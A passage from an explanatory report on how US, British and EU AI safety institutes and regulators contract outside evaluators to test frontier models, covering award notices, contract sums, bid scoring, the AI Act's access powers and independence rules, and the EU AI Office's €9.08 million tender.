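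In 2025 Scale argued that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing operations, which would be slow and expensive and would still fall short of demand. NIST has since built some testing capacity of its own. In addition to the institute's evaluations, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Scale still sees a large role for itself. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could repeat the DualChem process in any field the government cared about, to give the government "true governmentwide testing capacity", while officials would interpret the results and make policy.

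### Agreements with Korea and Singapore

Scale had said from the start that it hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the network of institutes. On 28 October 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute at a forum in Seoul. The only detailed account again comes from the company. According to Scale AI (2025), the two would share data, build benchmarks, attack models together to find weaknesses, and help develop international safety standards. Scale did not mention payment or a service through which developers could submit their models.

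As with DualChem, Scale produced a benchmark with a government body in Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and published the scores. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presented it in November 2026 as the first product of a memorandum between the two. The benchmark uses 1,860 scenarios from ten areas of law to test whether models can apply Singaporean law and notice when they need more facts. Scale ran it on 19 models.

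Unlike the other two, the Korean memorandum also covers policy. Scale and the Korean institute are to provide input on how the country implements its AI Basic Act and on its future approach to AI. Scale knows a great deal about testing models, so a government could reasonably want its advice. But the company makes its money from AI developers, one of which owns nearly half of it, and some of them are likely to be subject to the rules it is advising on.

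## Choosing evaluators by public contract in the United States and Britain

Scale AI's agreement with the US institute was not a purchase. When an institute does pay for tests, it normally has to let suppliers compete or explain why not, and then publish a notice of the award. These notices are short and sometimes wrong, but they are the best public record of what governments buy from evaluators. NIST buys for the US institute, and the science department, DSIT, for the British one.

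### How NIST buys tests

In 2025 NIST invited firms to bid for work on testing frontier models' chemical and biological capabilities. According to the request for quotations, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, NIST was testing models before their release and wanted outside help "on an as needed basis". It chose basic ordering agreements, which fix terms with several suppliers in advance but commit no money until NIST places an order. These agreements suit a buyer that knows it will need chemists and biologists but cannot predict which model it will test next.

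No supplier already held the work, and firms of any size could bid. NIST classed the services as commercial, which let it use simplified purchasing rules. It warned bidders that it still needed approvals under the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, might cancel without them, and would not refund bidders' costs. A large consultancy can absorb that risk more easily than a small nonprofit.

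Bids closed on 17 June 2025, and NIST made its awards on 14 August. NIST's award notice of the same title (2025) names five suppliers, none of them a university:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research contractor in Ohio;
- Deloitte Consulting, part of the accounting and consulting group;
- Frontier Design Group, of Alexandria, Virginia;
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts;
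- Signature Science, a scientific consultancy in Texas.

The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million. They ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend them by a year up to four times. The five suppliers probably share the ceiling, since NIST calls it the "total agreement ceiling value". But the commercial database Federal Compass lists the whole $3 million against SecureBio alone, so each supplier may have its own. If they share it and NIST makes all four extensions, the ceiling averages $600,000 a year for all five suppliers together, or about 6 per cent of the institute's annual budget.

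Being one of the five suppliers does not guarantee income. By December 2025 SecureBio had received one order, worth about $331,800 and dated 17 October, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. The entry does not describe the task. Signature Science (2025) announced that it could offer NIST laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming by its specialists in chemical and biological threats, but it did not mention any order.

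For cybersecurity, NIST used an existing arrangement that lets a preselected group of suppliers compete for its cybersecurity and privacy work. It restricted this order to small businesses and received two bids. Analygence, a Maryland company, won the order, worth up to $2,095,338, to develop tasks for assessing frontier models, according to *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), an entry in HigherGov, another commercial database of federal awards. NIST pays Analygence by the hour, so NIST bears the extra cost if a task takes longer than expected, at least up to the order's limit. NIST had committed $813,700 by the time of HigherGov's entry.

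Buying through an existing arrangement avoids a full tender, but NIST had presumably picked those suppliers for general cybersecurity support, which is a different skill from writing tests for AI models. The restriction to small businesses further reduced the number of suppliers that could bid, and with two bids NIST had little to compare.

The chemical and biological agreements expired on August 17, 2026, unless NIST exercised its first option. Analygence's order ended on August 31 with no option to extend, so NIST could continue the work only by amending the order or placing a new one. The award notice and HigherGov's entry predate these deadlines, so they don't show whether either arrangement is still running. Readers can check on SAM.gov, the federal government's contracts website.

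In February 2026, NIST also looked for companies that could host and run open-weight models for the institute's evaluations, as MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported. NIST's notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), gave firms two weeks to reply and was market research only, with no promise of a contract.

### How the British government buys them

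Britain began with direct awards, in which the buyer approaches one supplier without holding a competition. Purchasing law allowed this when, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. DSIT used that exception at least five times between September 2023 and February 2024, for contracts worth about £1.58 million in total. The first two went to Faculty (DSIT, *AI Safety Research Services*, 2023) and Trail of Bits. DSIT paid Trail of Bits £406,100 to develop tests of cyber capabilities (DSIT, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security*, 2023). The Taskforce's progress report of September 2023 had left unclear whether the government was paying the company.

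The other three contracts followed early in 2024. Trail of Bits received £255,600 for work on safeguards (DSIT, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024). FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, was to supply biology tests in which the model can use tools, for £235,084 (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs, an American security company, received £195,434 for work described in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024).

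Few organisations had tested frontier models in 2023, and a summit was weeks away, so some direct awards were reasonable. But DSIT used the same sentence to justify the awards in all five notices, changing only the supplier's name. Within five months, it had also declared Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs each the only possible supplier of work on cyber capabilities and safeguards. Their tasks may have differed enough to justify this, but the notices are too brief to tell.

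From mid-2024, DSIT bought mostly by call-off, choosing among suppliers already admitted to a standing purchasing list. It usually uses the AI services list run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency. DSIT does not have to advertise a call-off publicly, so a firm outside the list may learn of the work only when the award notice appears. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records one of the earliest call-offs, a £400,000 contract with Deloitte for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which received four bids. For a laboratory trial, DSIT used a separate list for research services and received two bids.

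A call-off can be awarded without competition. On Contracts Finder, one of the two government websites that carry these notices, the official category covers "a mini-competition or direct purchase". A closing date for bids suggests that other firms could bid, and the entries for Pattern Labs' later contracts have one.

DSIT opened its £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests to any bidder. Its notice, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), appeared on 13 August 2024 and gave bidders a month. Three bid, and Deloitte won again, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). The contract dates from 10 February 2025, almost six months after the notice. It was for 12 months and could be extended by six more if both sides agreed.

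Call-offs can be much faster. DSIT made two awards within a fortnight of the closing date, but Pattern Labs waited more than three months for its award. DSIT (2025) gives a closing date of 23 August 2024 and an award date of 23 January 2025 for a £692,955 series of studies of how far AI helps people carry out cyber attacks. Developers can release new models in that time, so a plan written for the bid may need revising before work starts.

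In January 2025 DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) also proposed giving the institute its own multi-supplier agreement, worth about £19.5 million over three years. It would have covered chemistry and biology, cyber misuse and safeguards, as well as subjects for which few contracts are visible, such as persuasion, criminal misuse and models that handle images and sound. DSIT expected to advertise the agreement on 1 May 2025, but no tender under that name appears to have followed. That summer DSIT awarded two contracts of £5 million each through the existing AI list, so it may have decided that it did not need a new agreement.

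### The main contracts

British sums exclude VAT. "Not stated" means that the notice or database entry gives no number of bids.

| Supplier | Task | Sum | Route | Bids | Awarded | Notice published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | | |
| Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio, Signature Science | Chemical and biological tests | Up to $3m, probably shared | Basic ordering agreements after open competition | Not stated | 14 Aug 2025 | 15 Aug 2025 |
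| SecureBio | First order under its agreement | $331,800 | Order | Not stated | 17 Oct 2025 | Database entry only |
| Analygence | Cybersecurity tasks | Up to $2,095,338 | Order under an existing arrangement, small businesses only | 2 | Sept 2025 | Database entry only |
| **Britain** | | | | | | |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber tests | £406,100 | Direct | 1 | 18 Sept 2023 | 6 Oct 2023 |
| Trail of Bits | Tests of safeguards | £255,600 | Direct | 1 | 1 Jan 2024 | 15 Jan 2024 |
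| FutureHouse | Biology tests | £235,084 | Direct | 1 | 18 Jan 2024 | 18 Jan 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests, safeguards, advice | £195,434 | Direct | 1 | 9 Feb 2024 | 9 Feb 2024 |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off | 4 | 2 July 2024 | 2 July 2024 |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory trial of uplift | £210,281 | Call-off | 2 | 6 Aug 2024 | 6 Aug 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Design of cyber tests | £459,000 | Call-off | Not stated | 17 Sept 2024 | 4 Oct 2024 |
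| Pattern Labs | Research on safeguards | £459,875 | Call-off | Not stated | 17 Sept 2024 | 14 Oct 2024 |
| Smarter Society | Administering an evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | Call-off | Not stated | 21 Oct 2024 | 9 Oct 2025 |
| Hack The Box | Simulated networks for cyber tests | £590,500 | Call-off | Not stated | 12 Dec 2024 | 6 Mar 2025 |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests, support for uplift studies | £950,000 | Open tender | 3 | 10 Feb 2025 | 17 Feb 2025 |
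| Rethink Priorities | Cyber and autonomy tests, research | £5,000,000 (first estimate £2,500,000) | Call-off | 18 | 1 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 |
| Prolific | Recruiting study participants | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 2 | 21 Aug 2025 | 18 Sept 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of the institute's risk methods | £63,543 | Direct | 1 | 2 Oct 2025 | 2 Oct 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | Not stated | 19 Dec 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 |

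### How a weighting decides between two bids

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, won by far the most competitive contract, for research and evaluations on cyber capabilities and on models acting autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. The contract is also the only British award in the table with usable scoring weights, which were 70 per cent for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value (wider benefits such as training or local jobs).

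The notice does not explain how DSIT turned prices into points. A common method gives the cheapest bid full marks and every other bid a share of them, equal to the lowest price divided by its own price. A bid's total is then:

0.7 × quality score + 20 × (lowest price ÷ bid price) + 0.1 × social value score

Suppose there are two bids, both invented. Bid A is better and dearer, and the two have the same score for social value.

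| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score out of 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Price | £2.5 million | £1.8 million |
| Social value score out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Points for quality | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Points for price | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| Points for social value | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **79.9** | **75.0** |

Bid A wins although it costs £700,000 more than bid B. B could win on price alone only by bidding less than £1.19 million, under half of A's price. It could also win by raising its quality score from 70 to just over 77, so a bidder on these terms should focus on the quality of the work. Social value could change the result only if B scored more than 49 points higher than A on it.

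The weights can change which bid wins. If DSIT had weighted quality at 50 per cent and price at 40 per cent, bid B would have won by 81.0 to 77.3.

A heavy weighting for quality makes sense here because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe, and the buyer may never find out. But it also makes the decision depend largely on the judgement of the people who mark the bids. In the example, a 15-point difference in their quality scores outweighs a £700,000 difference in price, and a well-written proposal may impress them more than it should. Asking each bidder for a few sample tasks, and trying those tasks on a released model, would give the markers better evidence of quality.

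Most of the other British award notices list price as the only criterion, which is probably misleading. According to the advertisement for the £950,000 chemistry and biology contract, price was not the only criterion and the others were in the procurement documents, but the award notice lists only price. Officials may have filled in the shortest version of the form.

The Rethink Priorities notice lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million, with no options to extend and no explanation for the difference. If bidders priced their work for £2.5 million, the other 17 bidders did not compete for the remaining £2.5 million.

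### What the suppliers deliver

Most of these contracts are for tests, or for the people and equipment needed to run them. Pattern Labs' two contracts of September 2024 are examples. Under the first, the company was to plan a set of cyber tests, justify its claim that the set was comprehensive, write the questions and advise on their use (DSIT, 2024). The second was for new attacks on models' safeguards, defences against those attacks, and collections of requests that a model should refuse (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs' team was to meet one of the institute's researchers every week, which gave the institute some control over the work while it was under way.

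The contract with Hack The Box, a British cybersecurity training company, has the most useful specification. AISI (2025) asked for a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, built to work with the institute's Inspect platform. For each task the company also had to supply:

- a worked solution, to prove that the task could be solved;
- an automatic marking program;
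- results from human testers, with an estimate of the expertise the task needs.

The specification also barred the company from trying out the tasks on any model that keeps logs.

Other cyber contracts follow the same approach. In December 2024 Rethink Priorities won £545,000 to build "capture the flag" tasks, in which the attacker must find text hidden on a target system (DSIT, 2025). Contracts Finder (2025) lists a seven-week contract worth £999,600 for cyber ranges that imitate company networks. Grey Swan, an American AI security company, received £440,000 for benchmarks of how easily attackers can bypass AI agents' safeguards (DSIT, 2024).

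Evaluations in chemistry and biology need more human work. Under the £950,000 contract, Deloitte was to write questions and marking schemes, supply experts whose scores could be compared with a model's, and have experts grade answers. It expected to subcontract the laboratory studies, which made up 9 per cent of the contract. Imperial College Projects, a company belonging to Imperial College London, was to run a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts with a biology task in a real laboratory, according to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). One group would have an internet search engine, another a leading AI model, and the third a human expert. The third group is valuable because it shows how the model's help compares with an expert's.

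Prolific, which recruits people for online research, had a £5 million contract to supply participants for about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people each, and for 20 to 40 larger studies of AI's effects on people (DSIT (2025)). That means about 4,000 people for the uplift studies and probably 20,000 to 40,000 for the others. Few firms can recruit so many, which may explain why this contract received two bids while Rethink Priorities' contract, for the same sum, received 18.

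DSIT paid Smarter Society, a small London company, £2.3 million to administer a fund for collecting tests from outsiders, because the institute wanted to "massively increase" its stock of them (DSIT, 2025). The contract lasted just over five months, so the sum probably includes money for the people who wrote the tests as well as the cost of administration. The contract notice does not name these people or give the number of tests that the institute received.

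The three latest awards have less to do with testing. SaferAI, based in Paris, reviewed the institute's own methods of assessing risk. DSIT (2025) gave only "absence of competition for technical reasons" as its reason for not holding a tender. That reason is hard to judge from outside, but a review costing about £64,000 would hardly have justified a six-month tender. RAND Europe was to develop ways of monitoring the risks from AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT (2026)). In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security and programme support at the institute.

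### Who wins

The winners of British contracts range from a global consultancy to small nonprofits, and several are American. The British institute seems to buy expertise regardless of where the supplier is based, while all five suppliers in the US agreements have American addresses. Deloitte has won work in both countries, through separate British and American firms.

Suppliers that have worked for the British institute tend to win more contracts. Pattern Labs' first contract was for £195,434, and its next two were worth about £919,000 together. Deloitte's contracts went from £400,000 to £950,000, and Rethink Priorities' went from £545,000 to £5 million. This may be sensible purchasing, since the institute can use a small job to find out whether a supplier can write tests. But earlier suppliers also learn what the institute wants, and that knowledge alone can help them write better bids.

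DSIT has made some effort to attract more bidders. In March 2025 it held an event in London to introduce the institute to suppliers, with places for those that could show relevant expertise. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) asked for firms that could develop tests, run studies with human participants, build research infrastructure, draw out a model's full capabilities or work on reducing risks. The Rethink Priorities competition, which drew 18 bids, ended less than four months later. The event may have increased that number, though the size of the contract would also have attracted bidders.

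### What the notices leave out

The notices for these purchases give the supplier and the price but little about the result. None names the losing bidders or gives the winner's scores. They do not identify the models that a supplier would test or mention access to unreleased ones. Most of the suppliers would not need such access, because they were writing tasks for the institute's staff to run. The need is less clear for contracts to attack safeguards, or for an October 2024 contract in which Faculty was to map the weak points of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" (DSIT (2024)).

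Some British notices include the contract itself, with confidential parts removed. Contracts Finder has the Hack The Box contract, DSIT's *Order Form* (2024), and Grey Swan's notice has a folder of redacted documents. These attachments are worth opening first because a two-paragraph summary can't show who owns a test or what a supplier must keep secret.

The published price may not be final either. In early 2024 DSIT extended a research contract for the institute by four weeks and raised its value from £267,618 to £392,487. The increase appears only in a separate correction, DSIT's *Variation to "Analysis and Research"* (2024), not in the award notice.

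Late publication is a bigger problem. DSIT announced Smarter Society's contract almost a year after awarding it and six months after the work ended. It published its notice of Rethink Priorities' £545,000 contract ten months after the award and two days after the contract ended. By then Rethink Priorities had won the £5 million contract, so the losing bidders could not have learned from that notice that the winner was already working for the institute. DSIT published both notices within a week of each other in October 2025, which suggests it was clearing a backlog.

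The notice for the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities appeared within two days, but others have taken so long that a lack of recent notices is weak evidence of a lack of recent contracts. The newest British award in the table for building or running tests dates from August 2025, and the institute has probably bought more since then. If DSIT took as long to publish a notice as it did for the Smarter Society contract, a contract from early 2026 might not become public until 2027.

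Some notices are also hard to find or contain obvious mistakes. Prolific's notice is titled "5000000", FutureHouse's is titled "235084" and SaferAI's is titled "Justification". One notice misspells Rethink Priorities as "Rethinks Priorities". Grey Swan's notice lists an award date of 28 August 2024, 20 days after DSIT published the notice and two months after the contract started. SaferAI's notice gives technical quality and price a weight of 100 each.

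A search by title or supplier will therefore miss some contracts. A safer method is to search both British websites for the institute's names and initials, then use the procurement identifier on each Find a Tender notice to look for related notices. For example, the two notices about the £950,000 contract have different titles but the same identifier.

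## Contractors for the European Union's AI regulator

The British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. When an outside evaluator tests a model for the AI Office, the results may therefore become evidence against the developer. The developer would then have good reason to attack the test, the people who ran it and any ties they have to its competitors.

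The Commission can buy tests from a contractor, much as DSIT does. It can also formally appoint an independent expert to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. The AI Act's independence rules cover the appointed expert but do not automatically cover a contractor that only supplies tests.

### The power to demand access

*Article 92* of the AI Act gives the AI Office its main power to evaluate general-purpose models. The office may evaluate a model to check that its developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is not enough. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", which are broadly harms on a scale that could affect the whole EU. This would typically follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but the wording does not require one.

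A case that ended in a fine would usually go through these steps:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission demands access in a decision that gives its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.
3. The AI Office's staff or appointed experts test the model.
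4. If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
5. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on advanced models since 2 August 2026, as it had announced (European Commission, 2026). The detailed procedure took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

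Under that procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as any access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also have the developer switch off logs that would record the tests. The UK institute had to negotiate for such access in 2023, and in January 2025 it still had no access to weights.

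The regulation also forbids developers from hampering an evaluation with technical or other constraints. Otherwise, a developer could technically comply with a demand for access by providing a connection too slow for thousands of automated prompts. The Commission can therefore set a minimum speed and capacity in its decision.

The grounds for a fine include refusing access, breaking the Act's rules and giving the Commission misleading information, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's copy of the Act's penalty rules. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover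 of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of its turnover, while the limit for a company with a turnover of €200 billion would be €6 billion.

Before it finishes a case, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach.

### Appointing an independent expert

Article 68 of the Act, which activeMind.legal, another law firm, reproduces, sets three conditions for appointed experts. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. An evaluator with no connection to OpenAI could therefore still fail the independence condition because of a connection to Google.

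The implementing regulation makes this stricter in some ways and looser in others. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because an evaluator that depends on the Commission for work may want to please it. But the Commission only has to "take into account" these ties, so a contract with a developer six months earlier does not automatically disqualify an evaluator.

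The expert must declare any interests, promise secrecy and maintain adequate information security, which the Commission checks before the appointment. The developer can submit objections to the choice but cannot veto it. The Commission may end an appointment if those objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the conditions. It may also do so if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if their security is inadequate.

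If the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, that evaluator can test the model even if the developer objects. The British and American announcements leave open whether outside evaluators in those countries can do the same.

The Commission can find experts in several ways:

- **An open call.** It invites applications against published criteria. It can put suitable applicants on a standing list and later appoint from the list without another selection.
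- **The scientific panel.** It can appoint a member directly.
- **Public procurement.** It can hire an evaluator through a purchasing procedure under the EU's financial rules.

The standing list would be especially useful when a developer releases a worrying model at short notice. The European Commission can also call on the panel quickly. It has recruited 60 panel members, with expertise that includes capability evaluation and cyber offence, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel. However, members serve as individuals, and testing a frontier model can take a team with its own computing resources, so the Commission would probably need a firm or a research organisation for the larger jobs.

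Panel members are subject to a firmer rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member cannot be employed by a provider or have a contract with one during the two-year term, where this could affect their independence. The Commission must publish members' declarations of interest, which also cover close family. If it appoints a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the appointment could compromise the member's other work for the panel. For instance, a member who was advising the panel on whether to issue an alert about a model might have to give up that task before testing the model.

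The 2026 regulation requires the same kind of declaration from every appointed expert, but it does not require the Commission to publish declarations from experts outside the panel. The public may therefore be unable to check whether a firm that tested one developer's model had recently worked for another developer.

### Criticism of the draft rules

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. In April, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft's independence test was weaker than those of the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. He pointed out that the draft covered contracts but not research grants, free computing or seats on advisory boards, any of which could make an evaluator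 dependent on a developer.

Because qualified people were scarce, he proposed that until August 2028 specialists could come straight from a developer, as long as they cut their ties to all developers before starting. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He also wanted evaluators to wait a year before taking a job with a developer, so that they would not write favourable reports in the hope of being hired.

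The final text met some of Uuk's objections. It requires a declaration of interests and allows the Commission to dismiss an expert, neither of which he had found in the draft. But it has no waiting period after an appointment and doesn't require experts to report a later job with a developer. By contrast, outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's file on a developer's behalf must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

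Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to allow enough time for complex evaluations, but the final regulation provides for neither. He also wanted an explicit right to test models with and without their safeguards. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards, but the Commission could probably obtain one if the developer's employees can use it.

### The €9.08 million tender

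In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to help the AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the total at €9,080,000. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The office needed help because it began enforcement with 36 people, about a third the size of the UK institute's technical staff alone, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It did have some testing experience. In July 2025, it was one of three members of the international network of AI safety institutes to run cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports.

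The tender has six lots, each a separate contract. Five deal with particular risks, and the suppliers' tasks follow much the same order in each, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

In risk-modelling workshops, the contractor and the AI Office work out how a model could contribute to serious harm. In a hypothetical case, they might divide making a biological weapon into obtaining a virus, growing it and spreading it, then ask which step most people fail at and whether a model could help with it.

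The workshops also have to produce a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the office should be concerned. The office needs it to know what to do about a model's score. In the invented case, a model might reach the threshold when it solves laboratory problems with viruses better than most virologists.

The contractor then builds new tests that are "private to the Commission" and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template so officials can assess different models in the same way.

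**Help with complex evaluations.** The office can call on the contractor for work such as red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them.

**Monitoring.** Regular briefings cover new models, incidents, safeguards and methods of drawing out a model's full abilities. The briefings keep the earlier work up to date, because a threshold based on 2026 models may miss a risk that appears in 2028.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. It could save the other contractors from each building their own way to connect a model to tools such as a web browser.

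Enforcement could make it harder to keep the tests private. If the Commission relies on a test in its preliminary findings, the developer is entitled to see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Some of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, under strict terms. The Commission's internal documents are exempt, but it is unclear whether a contractor's test questions would count as internal. A careful buyer would ask for spare questions to replace any it has to disclose.

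The notice does not include the criteria for choosing between bids, or the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest clauses. Those would normally be in the tender specifications and the contract. The clauses matter more here than in an ordinary purchase because the independence rules for appointed experts don't apply to suppliers that only build tests. If the contracts don't cover conflicts, the implementing regulation would not stop a supplier from building the Commission's secret tests while also advising a developer.

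### Who holds the lots

Winners started to announce their contracts in February 2026.

| Lot | Advertised value | Known holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2m | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8m | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | Leader unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming |
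| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Support for evaluating AI agents | €1.08m | Unclear |

The advertised values add up to the full €9.08 million, but the winners may receive different amounts. None of the winners' announcements includes a price. Readers can look for the missing names and final prices under the tender's reference number on Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's procurement website.

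FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads a consortium that will spend three years supplying the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio, which also has an agreement with the US institute, will contribute its existing Virology Capabilities Test, build new biology tests and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). The new tests are probably more valuable to a regulator, because developers have had time to become familiar with the existing one.

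Technopolis, a policy consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks such as discrimination and threats to free speech, which are harder to test for than knowledge of viruses. Its project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The group will produce risk models, tests and a "technical compliance toolkit". It had previously helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Because of that work, it should understand what developers must do to follow the code, but it may be slow to notice the code's weaknesses.

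The budgets are small for this much work. If all six contracts last three years, the tender is worth about €3 million a year. DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities is more than half the size of the whole EU tender. The first lot comes to about €600,000 a year for six organisations, or €100,000 each if they shared it equally. One laboratory trial like the UK institute's £210,000 study with Imperial College would cost more than a third of the lot's annual budget. The AI Office can probably afford a good set of written tests with this money, but few large studies with human participants.

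### When a supplier becomes an evaluator

Supplying tests can overlap with evaluating a model. The tender includes red-teaming on demand, and FAR.AI expects to assess frontier models. A contractor that runs tests on a publicly available model to check whether the tests work is acting as a supplier. But if the Commission has used its legal powers to get access to a model and wants the contractor to test it as part of a formal evaluation, the contractor is doing what Article 92 assigns to an independent expert.

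The Commission could presumably appoint the contractor as an expert, since the regulation allows it to choose experts through procurement. But the contracts began before the regulation existed, and the regulation does not state whether an earlier tender counts. The safest course would be a separate appointment for each evaluation, with a new check of the contractor's ties to developers. Otherwise a developer facing a fine could argue that the person who tested its model had no authority to do so.

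A contractor that judges a developer with a test it built is poorly placed to notice faults in the questions and may be reluctant to admit them. The AI Office could have its own staff run the test, or appoint someone else to do it.

### Results by late 2026

None of the six contracts appears to have led to a published risk model, threshold or test, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used a contractor's work in a formal evaluation or to impose a fine. This is only weak evidence of slow progress, because the new tests are supposed to be secret, the contracts had run for less than a year, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until August.

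ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, carried out the best-documented testing of frontier models by an EU body in 2026. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is not the AI Office, and there is no indication that the Commission used a formal demand to obtain either model, so The Next Web seems too generous in calling this one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create.

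The two cases show how much access by consent depends on the developer. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but waited five months for access to Mythos after Anthropic first announced it, even though 30 members of the European Parliament had called in May for ENISA to have access and Anthropic had agreed in principle in June. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. If that configuration has stronger safeguards than others, the tests may underestimate what the model can do.

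### Consent and compulsion

The table compares access under the British and American agreements with access under the AI Act.

| | By consent | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a test | The institute and the developer agree on it | The AI Office needs a legal ground and must consult the AI Board |
| Depth of access | Negotiated | Can include weights, source code and whatever employees can use |
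| Outside evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The Commission chooses; the developer can object |
| If the developer refuses | The institute goes without | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| If the result is bad | The institute gives the developer feedback | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

The Commission's position is stronger in almost every row, but consent has practical advantages. Testers often need the developer's engineers to explain how a model works or why a tool has failed, and they are likely to be more helpful when their answers cannot lead to a fine. Consent also suits routine testing before release, which the US institute does without the power to compel a developer. Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, so a developer might dispute a demand for access to one.

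A regulator can also benefit from a power without using it. Anthropic gave ENISA access the month after the Commission's powers took effect, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. That may have led Anthropic to grant access sooner, but the company had agreed in principle before then, and the Commission has not said why Anthropic granted access when it did.

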